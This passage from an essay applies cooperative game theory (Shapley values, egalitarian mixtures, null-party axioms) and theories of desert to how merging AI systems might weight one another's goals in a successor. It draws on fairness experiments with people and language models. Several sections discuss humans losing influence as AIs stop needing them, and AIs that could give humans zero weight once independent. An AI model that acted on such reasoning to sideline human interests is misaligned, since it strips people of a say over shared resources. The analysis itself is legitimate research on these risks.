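Behrle rejects Shapley values anyway, for two reasons. Nobody could calculate them for a whole economy, and it makes no sense to imagine specialised workers joining the economy in every possible order. An investment bank's analyst couldn't do the same job in an economy of one person, or of a thousand. The calculation is easier for a merger of a few AIs, and the second objection also seems weaker there. If an AI can only audit other AIs, its value on its own is zero, which is a sensible number to put into the formula.

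Another of Behrle's arguments applies more directly to weights. Suppose that 99 workers each make a difference of 0.001% to a joint product and the hundredth makes a difference of 0.1%. These differences total less than 0.2%. If we scale them up to cover the whole product, the hundredth worker gets about half of it for a tiny contribution. Behrle thinks nobody has earned the remaining 99.8% of the product, and that no argument from contribution prevents an equal division of it. Weights taken from such differences are scaled up automatically, because only the ratios between weights matter in a merged objective. To follow Behrle, the parties would first have to divide the unearned part equally, which would give the hundredth party a weight of about 1.1% and the others about 1% each.

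Most of the evidence that people find it fair to reward contribution comes from experiments in which subjects divide money they have earned. Behrle notes that these experiments almost never include cases where people produce more together than they could separately, even though that extra output is the reason to merge.

### What if a rival turns up?

Mulligan uses the Shapley value to work out what people deserve. In his example, a capitalist owns tools, and neither he nor the workers can produce anything without the other. One worker with the tools produces $10, and a second adds $7. The Shapley value gives the capitalist $9 and each worker $4, so Mulligan concludes that they deserve those amounts.

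With only one worker, the capitalist and the worker would have got $5 each. When a second worker joins, the first does exactly the same work but now deserves 20% less, and the capitalist deserves 80% more for the same tools. The same thing happened to the owner of compute who lost out when an identical supplier joined the merger.

*Desert* (Hurka 2014) discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, while the justice of their share of resources also depends on facts about others. If Scheffler is right about desert, a rival's arrival can change the first worker's Shapley value but not what that worker deserves, so the Shapley value must measure something other than desert.

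Treating desert as comparative suits weights, which only mean something relative to each other, but it doesn't justify Mulligan's numbers. Behrle gives the example of A, who deserves 4, and B, who deserves 2. If B gets 4 by mistake, A still deserves 4 in one sense, but in a comparative sense A now deserves 8, twice what B got. In Mulligan's numbers, the ratio between the first worker and the capitalist goes from 1:1 to 4:9 although neither has done anything new.

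Mulligan's views about luck support the same conclusion. If Mary and Rachel run equally good lemonade stands and Mary sells more purely by luck, Mulligan says they deserve the same income. Whether a rival arrives is usually luck too. Mulligan could answer that a good worker foresees which trades will get crowded, and that foresight is part of merit. That may work for a person choosing a career, but not for an AI whose developer chose what it would be good at.

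It is more natural to say that the first worker has lost bargaining power. In *Just Deserts?*, an essay against Mankiw, the economist Nancy Folbre argues that bargaining power explains much of what people earn and that theories of marginal productivity hide this. The Shapley value is good at measuring how much the others need you, but that depends on who else is around, and it's hard to see why you would deserve less because somebody else can do the same thing.

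### Is weight the right reward?

People who don't mind that J. K. Rowling earned a fortune would probably mind if she had also earned a million votes. Mankiw's examples are all about money, but a weight is partly a share of the proceeds and partly a say in what everyone's resources are used for.

Mulligan thinks that merit depends on context, so a pediatrician who plays the banjo brilliantly at home doesn't deserve a higher salary for it. He also borrows Aristotle's argument that the best flutes should go to the best flute players because flutes exist to be played well. Mulligan reasons that the point of economic life is to enrich us collectively, so the riches should go to those who do the most to produce them. But the purpose of a successor's weights is to decide what the successor will do. Aristotle's argument therefore favours the party whose goals would put the successor to the best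 use, and owning a lot of chips is no evidence of having good goals.

A defender could reply that merging AIs have no neutral way to judge one another's goals. A paperclip AI would also use a salary only to make paperclips, so a weight may be the only way to reward it. This is a fair reply, but it implies that the AI deserves a share and that the weight is only a means of delivering it. As the energy merger showed, weights of 7, 4 and 1 can give one party everything, so someone who believes in desert should work out the shares first and then look for weights that produce them.

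A separate worry is that an AI's weight might count for as long as the successor runs, even though the AI contributes its chips only once and they wear out in a few years.

| | What earns it | How long it lasts | What later contributions by others do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Work | One payment | Nothing |
| Company share | Investment, or work paid in shares | As long as the company | New shares dilute it |
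| Citizen's vote | Membership | A lifetime | Each new citizen gets one too |
| Weight in a merged objective | Whatever the parties agree to count | As long as the successor | Nothing, unless the agreement provides for it |

Company shares are the closest match to fixed weights. Mulligan thinks that people who invest income they deserve also deserve the returns, and a shareholder can keep collecting dividends for decades after the original money is gone. But if a company doubles its number of shares four times by selling new ones to other people, a founder who started with 50% is left with about 3%. A successor's fixed weights don't shrink this way, even if almost everything it owns after a century came from later work.

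A permanent reward for a single contribution can be reasonable. At an interest rate of 5%, anyone who lends out 2,000 units can collect 100 a year forever. But a weight usually gives its holder a fraction of the total, which may grow. Suppose a party's weight gets it a tenth of a successor's output, which starts at 1,000 units a year and grows by 3% a year. The party's income starts at 100 a year and passes 1,900 after a century. At the same interest rate, that income is worth 5,000 units today. If output grows by 4%, it is worth 10,000, and if output grows by 5% or more, it is worth more than any finite sum. So whether a finite contribution can be worth as much as a permanent weight depends on growth, and people who expect AIs to merge often expect very fast growth afterwards.

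The contribution may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose A supplies all the chips for a successor that will produce 100 units a year for 1,000 years, and that the other parties could make their own chips in two years. Without A they would lose 200 units out of 100,000. If A can produce nothing alone, its Shapley value is half of that, or 0.1% of the total. A rule that counted compute at the time of signing would give A all the weight. (If some enemy could take over during those two years, A's contribution would of course be far larger.)

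In *Desert or dignity?*, Napoletano argues that no one can deserve a wage, because a wage is part of an economic exchange. The same could be true of weights, which are the terms of a deal. The parties would then owe each other whatever they had agreed on. A party that contributed more would have a reason to ask for more weight, but if it accepted less, it could not complain of injustice.

### What may a party take when it leaves?

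So far we have assumed that the chips a party brings are its own. Mankiw's second argument for paying people their marginal products relies on the same assumption. He argues that any group should be free to leave society and live by itself. The economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that in a large economy, the only divisions of goods that no group would leave are the ones that competitive markets produce. Mankiw concludes that anyone who believes in the freedom to leave must accept market outcomes. But what a group can do after leaving depends on what it may take with it, and Mankiw lets people keep whatever goods and talents "nature endows" them with.

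The economist John Roemer proposed a different rule in 1982. In *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, Roemer sums it up like this. One group exploits another if three things are true:

- The exploited group would be better off if it left with an equal share, per person, of all the productive property that can change hands.
- The exploiting group would be worse off if it left on those terms.
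- The exploiting group would also be worse off if the other group left with only what it already owns.

People still take their own labour and skills with them, according to the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* quotes.

Suppose two AIs hold 90 and 10 chips, each chip makes one unit of output, and the merged successor makes 120. If each AI can leave with its own chips, they could make 90 and 10 alone, so merging adds 20. The Shapley value splits that surplus equally, giving them 100 and 20. If each has an equal claim to the chips, each could make 50 alone, and they get 60 each. The first division counts as exploitation under Roemer's definition because the smaller AI gets 20 but could make 50 with half the chips, while the larger one would fall from 100 to 50 in that case and to 90 if the smaller one left with only its own 10 chips.

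Both calculations use the same Shapley formula, chips and output, so the difference of 40 units comes entirely from who may take what. We can't use contribution to settle who owns the chips, because we need to know who owns them before we can calculate anyone's contribution. Sen made a related point in The New York Review of Books, in the exchange with Bauer that followed the review. He argued that owning productive resources is different from being productive, so someone who defends high incomes as a reward for production has to justify the ownership as well.

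A desert theorist would probably ask how the larger AI got its chips. Suppose it bought 50 with its own earnings and inherited the other 40 from a developer that had gone out of business. If Mulligan is right about inheritance, the larger AI deserves only the 50. If the two AIs split the other 40 equally, they would start with 70 and 30 chips and end up with 80 and 40 units.

Know-how differs from chips because every AI can leave with a full copy of it. In the earlier example, two AIs had 100 chips each, and one had algorithms six times as efficient as the other's. With private know-how, the more efficient AI got 850 units and the other got 350. If each could leave with a copy of the better algorithms, each could make 600 alone, and they would split the 1,200 equally. A rule that treats algorithms as common property therefore takes 250 units from the AI that had the better ones, although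 that AI can still use all of its code.

### Developers, authors and copiers

The chips and algorithms that an AI brings to a merger came from others. A company bought the chips, its staff wrote the algorithms, and a very large number of people wrote the text that the model learned from. If contributors deserve weight, it isn't obvious why only the AIs that sign the agreement should be counted as contributors.

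Suppose a developer trains a model on the work of a million authors. There is no model without the developer, and the model's value is 100 units times the square root of the fraction of authors whose work is used. The developer's Shapley value is about 67, and the authors share the other 33. Each author gets about 0.00003 units, and the model would lose almost nothing if one of them withdrew. If they formed a union and negotiated as a single party, they would get 50 together. Behrle has this kind of case in mind, where people make an enormous difference together but hardly any separately.

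In the energy merger, A's Shapley value was 7 out of 12, or 58%. If a third of A's value came from authors, anyone who thinks A deserves 58% of the weight for its contribution should probably give about 19 of those percentage points to the authors' goals. The same argument works for the engineers and the company that supplied the electricity. Behrle imagines a worker whose contribution would drop to zero if any one of ten other groups stopped working. By the measure that gives the worker credit, each group is just as important, so the worker's share is one eleventh. In a merger, the ten groups would get no weight unless someone listed them as parties.

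A current dispute raises the same questions about copying. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

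This disagreement would matter a good deal in a merger. In the earlier example of three AIs with 100 chips each, the copier could have matched A's sixfold lead in algorithms by distilling A's model. The successor makes 1,800 units whatever we decide, but we could calculate the Shapley values as if the copier had only the algorithms it would have developed by itself.

| What the copier would have achieved without distillation | A | Copier | Third AI |
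|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1,100 | 350 | 350 |
| Algorithms 2.4 times as efficient | 983 | 443 | 373 |
| Algorithms 6 times as efficient | 683 | 683 | 433 |

The first row applies if distillation explains the whole improvement, and the last if it made no difference. The middle row is for a copier that would have made about half the improvement by itself. Nobody can observe what a company would have invented without copying, so the parties would have to argue about it.

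Desert is a plausible reason to prefer the first row if the copier broke the rules, since otherwise copying would be rewarded. But if A learned from a million authors who never agreed to it, they could ask for the same adjustment, and A could hardly object after tracing the copier's know-how back to itself. Any difference between the two cases has to come from law or custom about what counts as fair use, which the Shapley value does not take into account.

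### Can an AI deserve anything?

Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation between a subject, the thing it deserves, and a basis, which is what makes it deserving. In the loosest sense, almost anything can be a subject. Joel Feinberg, who wrote an influential modern essay on desert, pointed out that works of art deserve admiration. A well-made AI could surely deserve admiration too, but deserving admiration does not give a painting a claim to a share of the ticket sales.

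The tests for deserving an economic reward are harder to apply. Mulligan and Behrle both accept Feinberg's test that you can deserve something on a given basis only to the extent that the basis is about you. An AI's skill at programming seems to be about the AI, even though other people put it there. Mulligan also looks for merit, such as good judgement and hard work, and allows talents that come from genes. He was writing about citizens, but it's hard to find a condition here that a capable AI would fail. Requiring people to be responsible for their talents and efforts would easily exclude AIs, but it would also make it hard to include humans.

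Whether an AI can be rewarded at all may matter more. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have robust agency. If an AI has neither, it's doubtful that a weight could be good for it, and the point of giving it what it deserves is unclear. If it has goals but no experiences, we might still say that a weight benefits it by advancing those goals, though this is an unusual kind of reward, more like a donation to someone's favourite cause than a salary.

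Desert is even harder to apply in a merger. Each party hands everything to the successor and may then shut down, so the agent that earned the weight may no longer be there to receive it. Its weight would then work like a bequest. Behrle, writing about past generations of workers, says that the dead have no claim to current output, however much they contributed to it. Others think we owe it to people to respect their wills, but we do that because they owned something and chose what should happen to it, which is a matter of title, not desert. Two AIs could avoid the problem if they rightly saw the successor as a continuation of themselves.

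It also isn't clear that the credit for an AI's work belongs to the AI. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that people who use language models can't take full credit for good results, although they may still deserve the blame for bad ones. The credit the users lose might go to the model, its developers, the people who wrote its training data, or nobody.

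If the extra weight goes to the model, developers can easily exploit the rule. A company that wanted more weight for its own goals could build an AI with those goals, give it a thousand data centers, and run it around the clock. Under a rule of weight for contribution, this AI would deserve a great deal of weight, all of it serving the company's goals. The company could repeat this as often as it could afford to. Parents can also raise hard-working children who share their views, but this takes about twenty years, and the children often come to disagree with them.

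## What does a contribution rule give to those who bring nothing?

The Shapley value gives nothing to a party that adds nothing to any coalition. If a fourth party, D, joins the energy merger but can't produce energy or help anyone else produce it, A, B and C still get 7, 4 and 1, and D gets 0. A party that adds very little to every coalition gets very little, because its Shapley value can't exceed the most it adds to any coalition.

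Getting a weight of zero is worse than getting a wage of zero. Someone without a wage may still have a home that other people have reasons to leave alone. But if the successor gives D's utility a weight of zero, and building a power plant where D lives would later serve its objective, the harm to D does not count against building it.

### Who could end up with zero?

Under a contribution rule, animals and future people would get nothing because they can't be parties to the agreement. Farm animals supply much of what people eat, but the rule would credit their owners. Future people may produce more than everyone alive now, but they can't sign it or hand over resources they don't have yet.

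A weak AI system could agree to a merger, but the others might not want it to join. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes tests of language models in pairs on 32 tasks, in which most pairs of a strong and a weak model did worse than the strong one alone. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value was 0.668 when it worked with a much smaller model. The Shapley value credits the smaller model for what it could have done alone, which lowers GPT-5's own value. A strong AI would do better to refuse such a deal, so the weak one would probably never be included.

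Humans are the most discussed case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well mainly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does all of this work more cheaply, people lose both their income and much of their influence, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

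*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism matters for forecasts but less for mergers, because AIs that could merge and run an economy would already be the result of that progress.

A contribution rule would, by design, make people's influence depend on their usefulness. Suppose humans and an AI can produce 100 units together and humans can produce nothing alone. While the AI can't produce anything alone either, each side has a Shapley value of 50. Once the AI can produce 90 alone, the humans' value falls to 5, and once it can produce 100, to 0. Humans who agreed early to a fixed weight would keep it after they stopped being useful, so it would be much better for them than a wage. But an AI that expected to become independent would prefer to wait.

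Humans might still be able to disrupt the AI's work. Kohlberg and Neyman's version of the null-player axiom applies only to players who can do no harm, so a population that could shut down data centers would get a share under their rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to shrink too. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, but a government with automated forces wouldn't face that risk, and it might also be able to stop protests before they grew.

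### A guaranteed floor

One answer is to guarantee everyone a minimum and let contribution determine only how the rest is divided. The parties could top up anyone who falls below the minimum, or give everyone the minimum and divide the rest in proportion to Shapley values. In the second row of the table, A and B top up D's share in proportion to what they each have above the minimum.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | A and B together |
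|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value only | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Top up anyone below 1 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pay everyone 1 first | 5.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 1 | 9.33 |
| Pay everyone 1.5 first | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

A and B can secure 10 without the others, so under the last two rules they would gain by leaving. Topping up takes less from A and B, but it gives C no reason to bring its fuel, because C gets 1 with or without it. If everyone receives 1 first, C gets 1.67 with the fuel and 1 without.

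No floor is completely stable, because A, B and C can produce all 12 units without D and could keep whatever D would have received. They need some other reason to give D a share, such as concern for D or a law they can't escape. An AI that signs before anyone knows whose algorithms will be useful might also want a floor in case its own are not.

A floor can protect people's comfort without protecting their influence. In the second and third rows, D gets about 8% of the total. If output grows by 3% a year and the floor stays at 1 unit, D's share falls to about 0.4% after a century. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. They think it would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends.

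A floor in money might not even protect comfort. AIs could bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities, so it would be safer to set the floor in land, energy and food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar scenario, in which displaced workers can't meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI is in wide use, by making sure people's needs are met.

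Who provides the floor also matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A floor inside the successor's objective would avoid part of this problem, since the successor would aim to provide it without continued pressure from anyone. But if the parties set the floor too low, people without influence would have no way to raise it.

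*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) points out that the Shapley value assumes scarce rewards, whereas developers can copy a trained model at no cost. Merging AIs could therefore give D their software and medical discoveries without having less themselves. They couldn't do this with energy, land or weight in the merged objective, where any weight for D reduces the influence of the rest.

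### Contributors who care about others

D can also enter the merged objective through another party's utility function. Suppose the weights are 7, 4 and 1 and utilities are logarithmic, but A's utility is 90% the logarithm of its own energy and 10% the logarithm of D's. The successor then gives A 6.3 units and D 0.7, and B and C get the same as before. A has no reason to leave over this, because it wants D to have that share.

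Animals and future people can't be on the list of parties, so they can get a share only if a party cares about them. One weakness of this route is that D's share depends on the shape of A's utility as well as on how much A cares. If A valued each unit of its own energy at 1 and each unit of D's at 0.1, with no diminishing returns, D would get nothing. The other weakness is that D gets what A wants for D, which may not be what D wants. An AI that liked having many humans around might keep billions of them in conditions they hated.

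There is some evidence about how much contributors give when giving costs them money. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), 96 students at a Norwegian business school each received 300 kroner, about $50, which they could invest. The researchers randomly assigned some students to get back double their investment and others to get back four times what they invested. They then paired the students and asked each to propose a division of the pair's total.

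The average proposal gave the other person 27%, and 31% of proposals gave them nothing. Of the 96 Norwegian students, 75 offered less than any of the study's three ideals of fairness would have required. The other person had usually invested something too, so someone who had invested nothing would probably be offered less. AIs won't necessarily behave like these students, and how much they care about others will depend on how developers train them.

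### Mixing in an equal share

The floors that everyone receives are already a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. An equal split of the 12 units would give each of the four parties 3. Averaging this with the Shapley values of 7, 4, 1 and 0 gives 5, 3.5, 2 and 1.5, the last row of the table. Game theorists call these mixtures egalitarian Shapley values, and the general formula is

(1 − δ) × v(N)/n + δ × φᵢ,

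where v(N) is the worth of all n parties together and δ is the weight on the Shapley value. With δ = ½, D keeps an eighth of the total however much it grows, while a fixed floor would become a smaller and smaller fraction. But A and B would stay only if δ were at least 0.8, which leaves D with 0.6 units.

As before, these numbers are shares, and the parties would still have to look for weights that produce them.

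The mixture also invites fraud. Suppose B registers 96 empty names, which own and do nothing, bringing the total to 100. Half of the 12 units are divided equally, so B collects 97% of that half and its total rises from 3.5 units to about 7.8. Under the pure Shapley value, the empty names would get nothing. This is probably the best argument for the null-party axiom in a world of software agents, which can create new identities very easily.

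The parties could prevent the fraud by reserving the equal part for humans, who are much harder to fake. They would then be giving people a share for being human, and would need an argument for that from outside the theory of contribution.

### Replacing the axiom

The null-party axiom is only one way to complete Shapley's list of axioms. Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or nullifying players*, replaces it with an axiom about nullifying players, whose presence reduces the worth of any coalition to zero, such as an AI with a virus that disables every system it connects to. Under the new axiom, a nullifying player gets nothing. Equal division of the total is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry and additivity.

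To see why, take a game that is worth 1 when the cooperating parties are exactly the members of some group, and 0 otherwise. If the group leaves anyone out, every outsider is nullifying, because adding an outsider brings the worth to 0. So the outsiders get nothing. The members are interchangeable and must get equal amounts, but all the parties together are worth 0 in this game, so the members get nothing too. If the group includes everybody, symmetry gives everyone the same amount. Any other game is a sum of these games, scaled up or down, so by additivity the parties split the worth of all of them together equally.

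The two axioms treat a spoiler differently. Suppose party 1 can produce 10 units alone, but party 2 ruins any project it joins, so together they produce nothing. Party 1's Shapley value is 5 and party 2's is −5, so party 2 owes party 1 compensation. Under equal division, neither owes anything. Each axiom sounds harmless on its own, but D gets nothing under one and as much as A under the other.

The problem with equal division in the energy merger is that A would get 3 units but could produce 4 alone. Van den Brink also studied a compromise, equal surplus division, in which each party gets what it could secure alone plus an equal share of the surplus. The surplus is 6, so A gets 5.5, B gets 3.5, and C and D get 1.5 each. A would no longer want to leave by itself, but A and B would still want to leave together. C might also complain that it contributes fuel but gets no more than D, which contributes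 nothing.

Other economists have changed the Shapley value in the opposite direction. In *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) split each synergy in proportion to what its members could produce alone. In their model of farmers who work equally well but own different amounts of land, each farmer's share of the harvest equals their share of the land. The rule isn't defined for the energy merger, because C can't produce anything alone. If C could produce a tiny amount, A would get about 8.67, B 3.33 and C almost nothing. C would get hardly more than D, even though C's fuel adds 2 units whenever A is present. A rule that favours those who already have something can therefore leave contributors with almost nothing.

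### What do people think is fair?

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, tested whether people accept the null-party axiom. They showed participants at Brown University how much money each pair of three recipients could make, and how much all three could make together. The participants then divided the full amount among the recipients, and their own pay didn't depend on the division. In one case, recipients 1 and 2 could make $60 as a pair and recipient 3 added nothing.

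The experiment had three versions. In the first, the recipients earned the goods that made up these amounts by answering quiz questions. In the second, they received the same goods at random. The third used imaginary musicians, with all amounts ten times as large.

| Version | People deciding | Average payment to the recipient who added nothing | Estimated weight on the Shapley value (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
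| Quiz | 89 | $11.34 of $60 | 0.37 |
| Random goods | 112 | $13.00 of $60 | 0.37 |
| Musicians | 85 | $95.44 of $600 | 0.61 |

The average choices roughly satisfied symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null-party axiom. De Clippel and Rozen prove that in games like theirs, where no party can make anything alone, the only rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity are mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. These mixtures explained about 98% of the variation in the average payments. With the same values of δ, D would get 1.9 of the 12 units in the energy merger under the first two versions and 1.2 under the third.

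Whether the recipients had earned their goods or received them by luck apparently made no difference. This is surprising if people reward contribution because they think contributors deserve it. But the people deciding didn't know how hard the quiz was, so they may have treated its results as luck too. In two later experiments, with about 75 crowdworkers each, the recipients could make something alone. People gave these stand-alone amounts much more weight than the Shapley value does, and their choices also violated additivity.

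The Norwegian experiment gives a better idea of which inputs people hold others responsible for. Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and makes 800, and the other invests 100 at the low rate and makes 200. A strict egalitarian would give them 500 each. A liberal egalitarian, who holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, would split the money in proportion to their investments, 667 to 333. A libertarian would let each keep what they made. Cappelen and colleagues estimated from the students' proposals that 43.5% of them were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians.

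Only the strict egalitarians would give anything to a student who invested nothing. But every student had money to invest, so the experiment doesn't show what the liberal egalitarians would give someone who had nothing to invest. People whose jobs AI has taken over may be in that position, and animals are.

Both experiments used small groups at universities, and opinions differ between groups. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, found that the view that only merit justifies inequality is most common in Western countries, while the egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many other countries. In an experiment by Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), MBA students at an Ivy League university chose much more unequal divisions than the average American, whether the inequality came from luck or merit. If people like these students negotiated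 a merger, D would probably do worse than the averages suggest.

### How do language models divide things?

No published study appears to have given language models de Clippel and Rozen's task, so there is no estimate of δ for an AI. The closest is *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), in which a model repeatedly assigns work to members of a simulated community who differ in ability. Giving the work to the most able members raises output but makes incomes less equal than spreading it out. Many models strongly favoured output over equality, and a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it balanced the two.

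Another study points the same way, although its recipients contribute nothing. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah told several leading models to be fair, and the models tended to raise total welfare instead of equalising benefits. This preference can help a party that contributes nothing, if that party gains more from a unit of energy than the others would. It hurts D if A can turn the same unit into more energy. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models' choices aligned poorly with people's preferences about how to divide things.

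Models can also make generous offers. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* tested them in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Some models made rational or human-like offers, and others gave away unusually large shares. But D, unlike the second player in this game, can't veto the deal.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes a way for self-interested language-model agents to bargain over side payments, using estimates of their Shapley values. In its simplest example, one agent can escape from a room only if the other takes a loss to help it, so without a side payment neither acts. Their Shapley values are equal, so the agent that escapes compensates the one that helped. An agent that couldn't help anyone would have no claim to a payment.
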